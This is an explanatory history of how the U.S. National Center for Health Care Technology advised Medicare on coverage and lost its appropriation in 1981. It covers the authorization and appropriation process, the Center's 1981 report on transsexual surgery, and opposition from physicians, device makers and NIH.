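# How the National Center for Health Care Technology lost its funding in 1981 and the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research nearly lost its own in 1995

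## What were the two agencies, and how can Congress close one without repealing its law?

The National Center for Health Care Technology (the Center) and the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) were small offices in the U.S. federal health department. Their staff studied which medical treatments work and advised others on their findings. Congress created the Center in 1978 but gave it no money for the budget year that began in October 1981, so it closed. It created AHCPR in 1989. In 1995, members of the House of Representatives tried to end AHCPR after back surgeons complained about its work, but the agency survived. Since 1999 it has been called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

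The two agencies' findings mattered to doctors and manufacturers largely because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has to decide what it will pay for. Neither agency treated patients, licensed drugs or paid medical bills.

### Health care technology and its assessment

The *Health Services Research, Health Statistics, and Health Care Technology Act of 1978*, which created the Center, defined a health care technology as any "discrete and identifiable regimen or modality" used to diagnose or treat illness, prevent disease, keep patients well or help deliver care. This is much broader than the usual meaning. *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology* (Blumenthal, 1983), a history of the Center, observed that most people take the word "technology" to mean large, expensive machines such as CAT scanners. The Act's definition also covers drugs, artificial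 hips, blood tests, a six-week course of exercise for a bad back and a particular way of doing an operation. Spinal fusion, surgery that joins two or more vertebrae, is a technology even when the surgeon uses no metal screws or rods. Anyone who assesses technologies under this definition is therefore also assessing doctors' everyday decisions.

Technology assessment is the systematic study of whether a technology is safe, whether it works and whether it is worth its cost. Congress also told the Center to consider social, ethical and economic effects. In gastric freezing, for example, doctors once chilled the stomachs of ulcer patients in the hope of healing them. Several patients died, and the treatment had no known benefit. An assessor would first collect the published reports and count the injuries and deaths, then compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, because some ulcers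 heal by themselves. If the treated patients did better, the assessor would weigh that benefit against the price of the machine and the hospital stay.

Some of this work produces new evidence, mainly through clinical trials, and some only gathers and weighs existing evidence. The first kind costs far more. Goodman's *The Scope of U.S. Medical Technology Assessment*, a survey for the Institute of Medicine in the mid-1980s, estimated that Americans spent $384.3 billion on health care in 1984 and about $1.3 billion, or a third of one percent of that, on all kinds of assessment. Clinical trials accounted for $1.1 billion of the assessment spending, of which drug companies paid perhaps $750 million. Health services research, which studies how hospitals, insurers and clinics organize and deliver care, accounted for up to $200 million. Everything else, including the reviews that Medicare relied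 on, came to less than $50 million.

The money also went mostly to one kind of technology. Goodman judged the testing of drugs and devices before sale adequate, but the study of medical and surgical procedures inadequate. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, while a surgeon with a new operation faces no such federal test.

### How Medicare decides what to pay for

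Congress set up Medicare in 1965 for people aged 65 and over and later extended it to people with permanent disabilities. It had 68.5 million members in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage* (2025). The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA) ran the program while the Center existed and during AHCPR's early years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it now.

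CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services* sets out three tests that a treatment must pass for Medicare to cover it. It must belong to a category of benefit that the law provides, such as inpatient hospital care. The law must not exclude it, as it does most cosmetic surgery. And it must be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury, or for improving the function of a malformed body part. This last test is the one that requires judgment, and the answer can depend on the patient as well as the treatment. Medicare covers power wheelchairs, for instance, but a power wheelchair is not reasonable and necessary for everyone who wants one.

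Medicare never rules explicitly on most treatments. It generally pays for an item that fits a benefit category, has a billing code and comes with a doctor's prescription. Explicit coverage decisions are made nationally or, more often, locally. A national decision binds both the private contractors that process Medicare claims and the officials who hear appeals. Where no national decision exists, each contractor can set a policy for its own region or judge claims one at a time.

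A national coverage decision now takes nine to twelve months, and CMS's *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline* lists the steps. CMS announces the review, its staff examine the evidence, and it issues a proposed decision within six months, or within nine if it requests an outside technology assessment or convenes its expert advisory committee. It may request the assessment because the evidence is thin, experts disagree, or its own staff lack the right training. The public then has 30 days to comment, and CMS must publish the final decision within 60 days after that. CMS can refuse coverage, grant it, or grant it only for patients who take part in an approved study that will produce better evidence.

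In the 1970s, when a question came up, HCFA officials informally asked government physicians, scientists at the National Institutes of Health or outside experts. The answers came slowly and varied in quality. Blumenthal quotes a former HCFA official who thought the process was "ripe for suit or scandal". The House members who wrote the 1978 law hoped that the Center would give Medicare faster and better advice.

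Such advice could cost surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers money. For example, a surgeon might do 100 operations of one kind in a year, 40 of them on Medicare patients, for a fee of $2,000 each (the figures are invented). If Medicare stops paying for the operation, the surgeon could lose $80,000 a year, since few patients will pay the bill themselves. The hospital may lose 40 admissions. If each operation uses $5,000 worth of screws and rods, the manufacturer could lose $200,000 in sales from this one surgeon. The losses could also extend beyond Medicare, because private insurers, hospitals and courts can act on the same findings.

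The Center only advised HCFA, which was free to ignore its opinions. Blumenthal found that important groups outside government still regarded the Center as something close to a regulator, because its advice affected which new products would sell and which treatments doctors could choose for their Medicare patients.

### Authorization and appropriation

Most federal offices depend on two kinds of law. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains how they differ. An authorization gives part of the government the power to act. It can create an agency, assign it duties and limit how much Congress may later spend on it, but it does not provide money. An appropriation does that by permitting the agency to make commitments and draw payments from the Treasury, usually for a single fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). Different committees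 of Congress write the two kinds of law.

The Constitution requires an appropriation but not a prior authorization. Congress made its own rule that an authorization should come first, which the House formally adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, and Congress can set that rule aside.

Suppose Congress passes a law creating an Office of Bridge Inspection. The law requires the office to inspect every federal bridge once a year and authorizes up to $10 million a year for three years. Congress appropriates $4 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, which is lawful because the $10 million was only a ceiling. In the third year, the spending bill contains nothing for the office. The office is still legally required to inspect bridges, because withholding money does not repeal the law. But it cannot pay its inspectors, and its parent department cannot make up the gap with money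 Congress gave it for road repairs unless another law allows the transfer, so the inspections stop.

Withholding an office's funding is a much easier way to close it than repealing its law. Repeal requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. To cut off funding, opponents need only keep one line out of a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway. The office's supporters must then find the votes to fund it, and they must do so every year.

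Congress can authorize money for an agency and then appropriate much less, or nothing. In 1978 it authorized $15 million for the Center's first year, $25 million for its second and $33 million for its third, a total of $73 million. It appropriated $7.8 million over the three years, about 11 percent of that total. In 1981 it renewed the authorization, at $12 million for a further three years, and then appropriated nothing for the first of them. Most of the Center's budget had gone to research, and the 1978 act barred the health secretary from signing contracts unless Congress had already appropriated the money for them.

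Congress often does the opposite and funds programs whose authorizations have expired. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office counted 512 lapsed authorizations for programs that still received money in fiscal 2026, totaling $494 billion. A program can therefore run for years after its authorization expires, as long as Congress keeps funding it.

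Medicare's payments to doctors and hospitals do not depend on this yearly vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that well over half of federal spending goes to programs whose authorizing law also provides the money. These include most of the large benefit programs. Medicare could therefore keep paying for an operation year after year without a new decision, while the office that studied whether the operation worked needed new funding from Congress each autumn.

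### The organizations and the dates

Several other organizations recur in this history. HCFA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) belonged to the same department as the Center. NIH was the world's largest supporter of health research, with a budget of $3.2 billion in 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a congressional staff agency that studied technical questions. Congress asked it in 1975 to look into medical technology, and its reports helped bring about the 1978 law.

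The American Medical Association (AMA) was the largest organization of American physicians, and by 1985 it had a small technology assessment program. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association (HIMA) represented about 450 makers of medical devices. The North American Spine Society (NASS), a society of spine specialists, became involved only in the 1990s.

Today's agency, AHRQ, leaves the Center out of the list of predecessors on its official timeline. That is correct as a matter of organizational descent, because AHCPR grew out of an older office, the National Center for Health Services Research, which existed alongside the Center and outlived it. But the Center and AHCPR are connected by the job of advising Medicare, which passed to the older office after the Center closed.

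- November 1978: Congress creates the Center.
- October 1981: The Center closes for lack of an appropriation. A less visible unit in the National Center for Health Services Research soon takes over its advisory work for Medicare. By 1985 this unit, the Office of Health Technology Assessment, has a budget of about $0.7 million.
- 1984: Congress sets aside money to expand assessment at the National Center for Health Services Research.
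- 1985: That office becomes the National Center for Health Services Research and Health Care Technology Assessment.
- 1989: Congress raises it to the rank of a full agency and renames it AHCPR.
- 1995: AHCPR survives a move in the House to end it.
- December 1999: AHCPR becomes AHRQ under the Healthcare Research and Quality Act.
- July 2026: AHRQ begins to cancel research and training grants that are already under way, at least 150 of them by the count in AcademyHealth's *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026). AcademyHealth is a society of health services researchers that lobbies for the agency's budget. Many of the grants had already faced indefinite delays, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026). Congress had appropriated $345 million for the agency for fiscal 2026, but Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled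 an Agency Devoted to the Safety*, reports that it had spent less than $15 million on grants and had issued no new one in over a year.
- November 2026: Senate appropriators propose about $330 million for AHRQ in fiscal 2027, with instructions to keep a working grant program and adequate staff. Much of that guidance is not binding, as AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026) points out, and negotiations over the bill continue.

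## What did the National Center for Health Care Technology do in its three years?

The Center answered more than 70 requests from Medicare officials, supported about 20 research projects and compiled a list of medical technologies that doctors were about to adopt. Medicare took its advice in nearly every case. But the Center never used its power to recommend standards for medical practice, and its research program stayed tiny. Congress had planned something larger in 1978, after a dispute over how closely the Center should be involved in Medicare's payments.

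### How the 1978 act came about

The idea for the center began in the Senate, where a health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy, a Democrat from Massachusetts, held hearings in the summer of 1977 on why new medical technologies spread so quickly. Charles Sanders, the general director of Massachusetts General Hospital, testified that patients assumed newer care was better and that the government paid for research that kept producing new devices and procedures. He added that insurers, including the government, reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so a hospital could buy a machine and pass on the bill without anyone asking whether the machine was worth having. His testimony appears in *The National Institutes of Health Care Research Act of 1978* (1978), the Senate Committee on Human Resources' report on the bill that followed.

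Kennedy introduced that bill on January 31, 1978. It would have created a group of research institutes modeled on NIH, including a National Center for the Evaluation of Medical Technology with up to $110 million over three years. He defended the plan a week later at a hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Human Resources' *National Institutes of Health Care Research Act of 1978* (1978). By one estimate, he said, greater use of technology caused half of the yearly rise in the cost of a day in the hospital. That had added $8 billion to $12 billion to the nation's hospital bill from 1966 to 1976, and in many cases nobody knew whether the spending had improved patients' health.

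The main account of what the Center did is a later history by David Blumenthal, who is very probably the David Blumenthal, M.D., listed in the hearing record as a member of the subcommittee's majority staff. The history relies heavily on interviews with officials who worked on or near the Center, so it is likely to be somewhat sympathetic to the project.

NIH's defenders objected in July 1978 that the new center would duplicate powers NIH already had. NIH institutes were spending about $120 million a year on clinical trials. The heart institute was already comparing coronary bypass surgery, which the bill's supporters kept citing as an example, with medicine alone. The critics also doubted that a small office could afford serious research. One NIH study of 50,000 children, on the causes of cerebral palsy, had cost more than $100 million. Even a modest study of electronic fetal monitoring,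 which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labor, would take five hospitals seven years and cost an estimated $20 million.

The last example also supported the case for the center. Some doctors blamed fetal monitors for a rise in cesarean deliveries, and the responsible NIH institute had the authority to investigate but had not begun a study. The Senate Committee on Human Resources had already argued, in its report on the bill, that the new center would complement NIH's work, partly by bringing clinicians, hospital administrators and regulators together to decide which technologies most needed study. NIH was also poorly equipped to judge whether a treatment was worth its cost. According to Blumenthal, none of the thousands of professionals it employed at the time was an economist.

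Julius Richmond, the assistant secretary for health, also had doubts. He told a House hearing that such a large reorganization would be premature and disruptive while the department understood so little about technology assessment. Under the final law, the Center's director reported to him.

The bill failed in the Senate on June 26 but passed there on August 9. The House passed its own version on September 25, both chambers approved a compromise in mid-October, and President Carter signed it on November 9. The compromise, the US Congress' *Public Law 95-623* (1978), dropped the new group of institutes and kept the technology center.

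It also settled a disagreement about Medicare. The House bill had required the Center to advise the health secretary on what Medicare and Medicaid (the federal and state program for people with low incomes) should pay for. The Senate bill had no such provision. In a memo, an NIH analyst reported the negotiators' explanation that they had made this advice optional, so that the Center "may make recommendations" on health care technology, including on reimbursement policy (Houser, 1978). Most of what the Center achieved came from this clause.

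The negotiators asked the Center to pursue two missions even-handedly. It was to get doubtful technologies examined more closely and help proven ones reach patients faster. Negative opinions on treatments served the first mission. Work on the second would have given manufacturers and doctors a reason to want the Center, but Blumenthal describes little of it.

### The mandate and the money

Congress required the Center to choose which technologies to study first, taking into account their risks and benefits, their cost, how widely doctors used them and how far along they were in development. The Center also had to help universities and research institutes set up their own assessment centers, three of which were to be running by September 1981. Any grant or contract with direct costs above $35,000 had to go to outside scientists for review and then to a new advisory body, the National Council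 on Health Care Technology.

The health secretary appointed 18 members to this council. They included physicians, hospital administrators, economists, lawyers, an ethicist and three consumer representatives, and at least two had to come from companies that developed or made medical technology. The heads of NIH, the Food and Drug Administration, HCFA and several other agencies also had seats. Industry and the rival agencies therefore had a formal voice in the Center's work from the start.

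The Center received far less money than these duties required. It got $7.8 million of the $73 million authorized, an average of $2.6 million a year. President Carter's budget office repeatedly cut the health department's requests for the Center, and the appropriations committees generally cut them further. Congress also limited the Center to 20 official posts, but its director, Seymour Perry, got the services of 39 people through what Blumenthal calls creative management. Perry, a physician, had come from NIH, where he had been in charge of getting research results into medical practice.

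The Center also had less time than the law implied. Its first budget year had already begun when Carter signed the act, and it did not start operating until 1979.

### Paying for new research

Research was the most expensive of the Center's three tasks and the one it was least able to carry out. By the fall of 1981 it was supporting about 20 projects for about $2 million a year, or roughly $100,000 each. That could pay for a review of published studies or a survey of how hospitals use a machine, but not for a large clinical trial. The fetal monitoring study that NIH's defenders had described would have cost two and a half times the Center's entire three-year appropriation. The critics of 1978 had been right on that point, though partly because Congress provided so little of the money it had authorized.

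The Center could also get research done with other agencies' money, because the act allowed it to set priorities for technology research across the whole health department. NIH spent more than $136 million on clinical trials in 1979. If the Center had persuaded NIH to redirect even 2 percent of that, it would have gained more research than its own budget could buy.

It never tried, and Blumenthal thinks its leaders knew that NIH would fight any attempt. David Calkins, an aide to the health secretary, told him that it could have worked only with pressure from the secretary, and technology research did not matter enough to the department's leaders for that. Perry did chair a committee that coordinated technology policy across the department. It was useful on Medicare questions but had almost no effect on how the department spent its research money.

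### Gathering and publishing what was already known

The Center's second task was to collect existing evidence, judge it and pass it on. This work quickly produced reports that officials could show to Congress.

The Center compiled the first known list of emerging medical technologies. The act required the heads of NIH, the Food and Drug Administration, HCFA and the Center for Disease Control to report each year on technologies under development that doctors seemed likely to use, and the Center drew on such information for the list. A list like this allows an assessor to study a technology before hospitals have bought the equipment and surgeons have built their practices around it, when a negative finding would cost far fewer people money.

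The Center also joined NIH in sponsoring several consensus conferences. At a consensus conference, selected experts from around the country evaluate one technology and try to agree on its safety, benefits and costs. They produce no new data, and doctors are free to ignore their conclusions.

The third part of this task was the most sensitive. Congress told the National Council to develop, where appropriate, "exemplary standards, norms, and criteria" for the use of particular technologies. A norm might, for example, have advised surgeons to try six weeks of exercise before considering spinal fusion for ordinary back pain. The Senate Committee on Human Resources wrote that it did not intend such standards to bind private doctors or to determine what Medicare and Medicaid paid for. It expected them to inform doctors and to give federal, state and local officials background for their decisions.

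Doctors had some reason to doubt that the standards would remain advisory. Under Kennedy's original bill, the council would have sent them to every Professional Standards Review Organization, the local groups of physicians who reviewed the care of Medicare patients, and reviewers would probably have used them. The final act required publication only through the National Library of Medicine, a much weaker arrangement. The council never issued any standards, but the AMA still objected to its power to issue them.

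### Advising Medicare

The Center was most successful at its third task, advising HCFA on coverage. The assistant secretary for health and the head of HCFA signed a detailed memorandum on how their offices would share the work. When HCFA officials were unsure whether Medicare should pay for a treatment, they sent the question to the Center. Its staff gathered and assessed the existing evidence and returned an opinion. HCFA then made the decision, and the contractors that processed Medicare claims applied it.

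The Center cleared a backlog of several dozen questions that were awaiting answers from government doctors when it opened. By Perry's count, it responded to more than 70 requests for information or opinions in all. About 40 percent of its opinions advised against coverage, and HCFA followed the Center's advice in virtually every case. If all 70 requests had led to formal opinions, about 28 would have been negative, but the number may be lower because some requests were only for information.

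This work was cheap. Blumenthal reports that it took between 30 and 40 percent of the Center's annual budget. If that share held for all three years, the work cost between $2.3 million and $3.1 million in total, or at most about $45,000 per request.

HCFA's record of agreeing with the Center shows that the Center had influence, but it is weaker evidence that the Center's opinions were correct. HCFA employed many economists but few physicians or scientists, so it was poorly equipped to check medical advice. It also had practical reasons to accept the advice, since a negative opinion could save Medicare money and HCFA could share the blame for an unpopular decision with the Center.

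### How much did the Center save?

Supporters credited some of these decisions with saving Medicare between $100 million and several billion dollars. The estimates came from the School of Public Health at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Center for the Analysis of Health Practices at Harvard's School of Public Health. Both groups produced them in 1981, when Congress was deciding whether to keep the National Center. The Harvard paper was still unpublished when Blumenthal cited it, and he does not explain how either group reached its figures or which produced the higher one.

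The range is so wide partly because nobody can observe how often doctors would have used a treatment if Medicare had paid for it. Suppose Medicare refuses to pay for a new $10,000 operation on the Center's advice (the figures are invented). The refusal saves $20 million a year if surgeons would otherwise have performed the operation on 2,000 Medicare patients a year, and $500 million if they would have performed it on 50,000. The saving falls to $4,000 for each patient who instead has a $6,000 treatment that Medicare covers. And HCFA might have refused to pay for the operation without the Center's advice, in which case the Center saved nothing.

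The billions are therefore best treated as a guess. It is much easier to believe that the Center saved more than it cost, because even a tenth of the lowest estimate would be $10 million, more than the Center's entire appropriation. But Medicare's savings benefited the public only if the refused treatments were poor. If an opinion was wrong, some patients went without care that would have helped them, and the refusal would still count as a saving.

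### The 1981 report on transsexual surgery

One of the Center's negative opinions led to a Medicare payment rule and was still affecting patients more than 30 years later. It concerned operations that change a person's sexual characteristics to match the sex they identify with, which doctors then called transsexual surgery.

In 1980 the Center commissioned Janice Raymond, already a prominent opponent of the surgery, to write a paper on its social and ethical aspects. Her book *The Transsexual Empire*, published the year before, fiercely attacked both the surgery and transsexual people.

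In 1981 the Center issued its own report, *Evaluation of Transsexual Surgery*. It found a high rate of serious complications and no adequate body of well-controlled, long-term studies of whether the operations were safe and effective. It called the surgery experimental and controversial, and recommended that public insurance not pay for it.

HCFA made this a formal national coverage decision in 1989, eight years after the Center closed. The wording closely followed the Center's report. Medicare would not cover the surgery because it was controversial, lacked good long-term studies and often caused serious complications. As a national coverage decision, the exclusion applied only to Medicare, though some later accounts describe it as a Medicaid ban. Many private insurers adopted similar exclusions and cited Medicare's policy as their reason.

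The policy lasted until 2014. In 2013 the health department invited public comments on changing it, then withdrew the invitation the same day and left the matter to its Departmental Appeals Board. Three legal organizations had appealed there on behalf of a Medicare patient who had been refused surgery. Medicare officials chose not to defend the policy. On May 30, 2014, the board struck it down after hearing evidence that the surgery was safe and effective and could no longer be called experimental. Medicare's local contractors then took over coverage decisions.

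The text of the 1989 policy suggests that Raymond influenced only part of the 1981 report, though critics often treat the whole of it as her work. Two of the policy's three reasons, the lack of good studies and the rate of complications, are ordinary medical findings that an assessor could have reached without her. The board's ruling does not show that these findings were wrong in 1981, because the board considered evidence from the decades in between. Raymond's influence is clearest in the third reason, that the surgery was controversial, for which the Center cited only her paper and a review of her book by the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz.

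That was poor practice, because an assessor who wants to know whether a treatment is ethically disputed should hear from more than one side, and the report's only sources on the point were a committed opponent and a sympathetic reviewer of her book. Public controversy also has no obvious place in Medicare's "reasonable and necessary" test, although the Center's own mandate covered social and ethical effects. When HCFA copied the Center's conclusion, it made a remark about social attitudes into a ground for refusing payment.

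The longer-lasting fault was that nobody updated the opinion. A finding that a treatment lacks good studies should expire once those studies are done. The Center closed within months of issuing its report, and HCFA then kept the conclusion in force for a generation. The procedures of the time allowed this however weak the opinion was.

One disputed report is not enough to judge more than 70 responses, and Blumenthal does not compare the Center's opinions with later evidence. He does say they were better than the advice HCFA had received before. Officials of HIMA, the device makers' trade group, privately agreed and also credited the Center for its openness. Their praise carries more weight than that of the Center's own staff, because a negative opinion could cost their members sales. But the standard was low, since they were comparing the Center with the informal inquiries it had replaced.

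## Why did Congress renew the Center in 1981 and then give it no money?

Congress handled the renewal and the money in separate bills, and the Center's supporters had much more influence over the renewal. In the House they tied it to a Medicaid measure that state governors wanted, and the renewal became law in August 1981. The money depended on the appropriations committees. President Reagan's budget contained nothing for the Center, the committees wanted to avoid a veto, and hardly any organized group pressed them to add the money. Doctors, device makers and NIH officials had all argued against the Center.

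### The physicians' objections

The AMA had opposed the Center from the beginning. Foote (1987), in *Assessing Medical Technology Assessment*, reports that the AMA saw the 1978 law as interference with medical practice. In 1981 it formally opposed the renewal, arguing that government officials were not competent to judge treatments and that the Center would lead to something worse.

Blumenthal quotes an AMA official as saying that "nothing in history suggests that any group other than the profession" could deal with questions of efficacy. The AMA applied this doubt about competence to the Center's staff, its National Council and any other government body.

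There is a serious argument behind this. A study reports how patients did on average, but a surgeon has to decide about one patient and knows that patient's age, other illnesses and earlier treatments. If a hypothetical operation helped 30 of every 100 patients and did nothing for the rest, an assessor could fairly report that it usually fails. But if experienced surgeons could tell in advance which 30 it would help, a rule against paying for the operation would deprive those patients of its benefit. Many accepted operations had also never gone through a good trial, so an assessor who insisted on one could reject much of ordinary surgery. Blumenthal, who was sympathetic to the Center, conceded that anyone who regulates medical technology directly must know how doctors should use it in a vast range of complicated situations.

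The AMA also argued that the Center was a first step toward government control of doctors' daily work. That could happen without anyone giving a doctor an order. If the Center advised against a treatment, Medicare might stop paying for it, private insurers might adopt the same policy, and a court hearing a malpractice case might treat the Center's opinion as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done. The doctor would still be free to offer the treatment, but few patients could pay for it and she would run a legal risk if it went wrong. Blumenthal agreed with the Center's opponents that its findings could influence hospitals, insurers, courts and state regulators. The exclusion of transsexual surgery later spread from Medicare to private insurers in much this way.

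The claim about competence is the weaker of the two. If surgeons can tell which patients an operation will help, a study of the patients they pick should show it. Until someone does that study, their confidence is only an opinion. Doctors had also been confident about gastric freezing. The public could not count on the profession and the manufacturers to do such studies unprompted either. Foote gives several reasons: clinical testing is slow and expensive, competitors can use the results without paying for them, and a company that reveals a problem with its own product may invite lawsuits.

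The medical profession was also divided. The American College of Physicians, a society of internal medicine specialists, was among the organizations that defended the Center at the House hearing in 1981.

The government already had the control the AMA feared. Medicare could pay only for "reasonable and necessary" care, so officials had to decide what that was whether or not the Center existed. Closing it would leave them making the same decisions with worse advice. But the AMA had a reasonable case against the council's authority to write "exemplary standards, norms, and criteria", which it singled out for attack. Medicare did not need those standards to make its decisions, and they were the part of the law that came closest to telling doctors how to practice.

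### The device makers' objections

HIMA worried that evaluations could be badly timed or wrong. It argued that misguided evaluations could discourage innovation and damage small, new companies that depended on a single device.

Suppose a company sells only one product, a $4,000 implant, and hopes to pay for a long-term study out of its first few years of sales. After one year, an assessor accurately reports that no long-term studies exist. Medicare declines to pay, sales collapse, and the company abandons the study, so nobody learns whether the implant worked. A large manufacturer in the same position would lose one product among hundreds and could afford to finish the research.

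This explains why HIMA particularly wanted to abolish the Center's list of emerging technologies. The list let assessors look at a device early, when a new company is most vulnerable because it has the least evidence for the device and no income from earlier sales.

The danger is real, but it comes mostly from treating "unproven" as "useless". Medicare can avoid that by paying for a new treatment only within a study, as it sometimes does today. Waiting to evaluate a procedure can also hurt patients, who may undergo something useless or harmful for years before anyone checks it. About 60 percent of the Center's opinions did not advise against coverage, and a favorable opinion from a federal office could help a small company that doctors had never heard of. Blumenthal names no company that the Center ruined, although three years may have been too short for such cases to appear.

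In private HIMA took a softer line. Its officials thought Medicare would keep making coverage decisions anyway, and in background talks with House and Senate staff they did not oppose keeping the Center's role in those decisions. Since HCFA was going to regulate anyway, one HIMA staff member said, "let's get the best information". This was consistent with HIMA's public position, because a manufacturer whose device HCFA was going to judge had good reason to prefer an open review by scientists to a few private telephone calls, but equally to want no review until HCFA asked for one.

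### Rivals inside the health department

The Center also had opponents in its own department, and its supporters made matters worse by trying twice, without success, to pay for it with NIH's money. The department asked the appropriations committees to divert part of NIH's budget to the Center for its first year. In the last stage of the fight over fiscal 1982 funding, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, proposed on the House floor to fund it out of NIH's 1981 appropriation.

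The amounts would have been trivial for NIH, since even $3 million was only about 0.1 percent of its 1979 budget. But a successful transfer would have set a precedent, and the Center already had legal authority to set priorities for technology research throughout the department. The Association of American Medical Colleges, whose members depended on NIH grants, warned in 1980 that political pressure for quick practical results could harm basic research, and it opposed forcing NIH to broaden its mission.

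NIH was very good at defending itself. According to Blumenthal, it was the only major health program dependent on annual appropriations that escaped absolute cuts in the first two Reagan budgets. Biomedical science could also send famous witnesses to Congress, while the Center had nobody comparable to speak for it. A U.S. House hearing record from the 1981–82 Congress shows the Nobel laureates James Watson and George Snell among one morning's witnesses before an appropriations panel.

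The Center's closest rival within NIH was the Office for Medical Applications of Research (OMAR). NIH set it up in the late 1970s, after years of resisting requests from members of Congress to interpret its research for practicing doctors. OMAR had six staff and about $2 million, and it worked entirely through consensus conferences, holding no more than seven a year. Perry headed OMAR before he moved to the Center, according to his obituary, *In Memoriam Sy Perry*.

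His old office, OMAR, became one of the Center's most damaging critics. Its officials saw interpreting medical research as their own job and called the Center a "post office" that passed NIH's data on to other bureaucrats. They told congressional staff that the government could do without the Center. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, publicly quoted these remarks to justify opposing the renewal, but mistakenly attributed them to NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson. Opponents could now cite the government's own scientists as well as the AMA.

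The complaint had some substance, because both offices reviewed evidence on safety and efficacy and had sponsored conferences together. But OMAR did not study costs or social effects, and it deliberately avoided decisions about payment. It also avoided taking sides between researchers. An NIH official told Blumenthal that his colleagues found the idea of choosing between one scientist's data and another's "an alien thing".

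OMAR survived the first Reagan budgets intact. Industry did not consider it a threat, partly because nobody expected its conferences to change what regulators or insurers did. Foote likewise attributes its survival to its harmlessness and to the political strength of NIH. These two explanations are hard to separate because OMAR was both harmless and well protected. Its harmlessness might not have saved it without NIH's support, which might have protected even a bolder office.

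### How the House saved the Center's legal authority

The Center's authorization was due to expire on September 30, 1981. By then two men who had dealt with it in Congress held the offices that mattered most to its survival.

David Stockman directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews departments' budget requests before the president sends them to Congress. As a congressman in 1978, he had opposed the Center in committee. He called the Center and its supporters "latter-day Luddites", after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Colleagues at OMB said he had decided to get rid of the Center before he took the job.

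Richard Schweiker, the health secretary, had cosponsored the original bill when he was the senior Republican on Kennedy's health subcommittee. But he had strongly objected to giving the Center any regulatory power, direct or indirect, including a role in Medicare's coverage decisions. The final law gave it that role anyway. When OMB refused to put any money for the Center in the 1982 budget, Schweiker could have appealed but didn't.

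The administration also opposed the renewal, and the Senate's new Republican majority agreed. Waxman saved it in the House. During floor consideration, the renewal was attached to a Medicaid proposal that the governors strongly supported, which gave members who wanted the Medicaid provisions a reason to accept the Center too.

Blumenthal does not describe the Medicaid proposal, but it was very probably the House's alternative to a cap on federal Medicaid payments. *Legislative News*, a report from the time, predicted that the cap would be the hardest of Reagan's health cuts to get through Congress and noted that Waxman was especially critical of it. According to the negotiators' report on the final bill, U.S. Congress' *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981* (1981), the Senate would have let federal payments to each state rise by 9 percent in 1982 and only by the general rate of inflation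 after that. The House would have kept the payment formula and cut each state's total by 3 percent in 1982, 2 percent in 1983 and 1 percent in 1984.

The difference could be large for a state whose costs were rising quickly. In an invented example, a state received $1 billion in 1981, its Medicaid costs grew by 15 percent a year, and general inflation was 7 percent. By 1983 the old formula would entitle it to about $1.32 billion. The House plan would cut that by about $26 million and the Senate cap by about $156 million. Governors therefore had strong reasons to back the House version, whatever they thought of technology assessment.

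On June 26 the House voted 217 to 211 to replace parts of its budget bill with provisions that Reagan had endorsed. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 102* lists the committees whose work the House replaced, and Energy and Commerce, the parent of Waxman's subcommittee, is not among them. The vote therefore seems to have left Waxman's provisions untouched.

House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a single bill. They adopted the House approach to Medicaid with larger reductions, and the House also prevailed on the Center. Estimates of what the Center's advice had saved Medicare strengthened the House Democrats' case and softened the opposition of Hatch, who now chaired the Senate committee responsible for the Center's law. But Hatch's staff had been working closely with the AMA and HIMA, and he insisted on removing the words "standards, norms, and criteria".

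### What the renewed law said

The negotiators changed much more than those words. The table compares the 1978 act with the version that became law on August 13, 1981.

| Subject | 1978 act | 1981 act |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | $73 million over three years | $12 million over three years ($3 million, $4 million and $5 million) |
| Advice on payment policy | The Center "may" give it | The Center "shall" give it, as a priority |
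| Guidance on using technologies | The council develops "exemplary standards, norms, and criteria" | The council develops "information" |
| Emerging technologies | Other agencies report them to the Center every year | Congress repeals this requirement |
| Innovation | No provision | The Center must not "unreasonably inhibit" it |
| Overlap with other agencies | The Center consults and cooperates with them | The Center must also avoid duplicating their work |
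| Council seats for industry | At least two | At least three |
| Government members of the council | Ex officio members | Ex officio members without a vote |

The renewal gave something to each of the Center's opponents. The AMA had got rid of the standards. HIMA had got rid of the reports behind the list of emerging technologies, and had gained a clause on innovation and a third seat for industry. The rule against duplication addressed NIH's complaint. In the same act, Congress stopped the National Center for Health Services Research from using its main grant program to fund clinical research designed chiefly to test whether treatments work, a field that NIH dominated.

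By contrast, the renewal strengthened the Center's role in advising Medicare. Blumenthal writes that the renewal left this role intact, but it changed "may" to "shall." Members of Congress had reviewed the Center's duties one by one, and they chose to reinforce the one most likely to cost doctors and manufacturers money.

The new spending ceiling was also less severe than it looks. The $3 million allowed for fiscal 1982 was slightly more than the Center had actually received in an average year. If Congress had appropriated the full amount, the Center could have continued at roughly its old size, though inflation would have reduced what the money could buy.

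### How the money failed to arrive

The appropriations committees gave the Center nothing. Since OMB had requested no money for it, the committees would have had to add it to the spending bill against the president's wishes, and Blumenthal reports that they were anxious to avoid vetoes. The governors' support did not help, because the governors already had their Medicaid provisions and the spending bill was separate. Waxman's attempt to take the money from NIH only set the Center against a far more popular agency.

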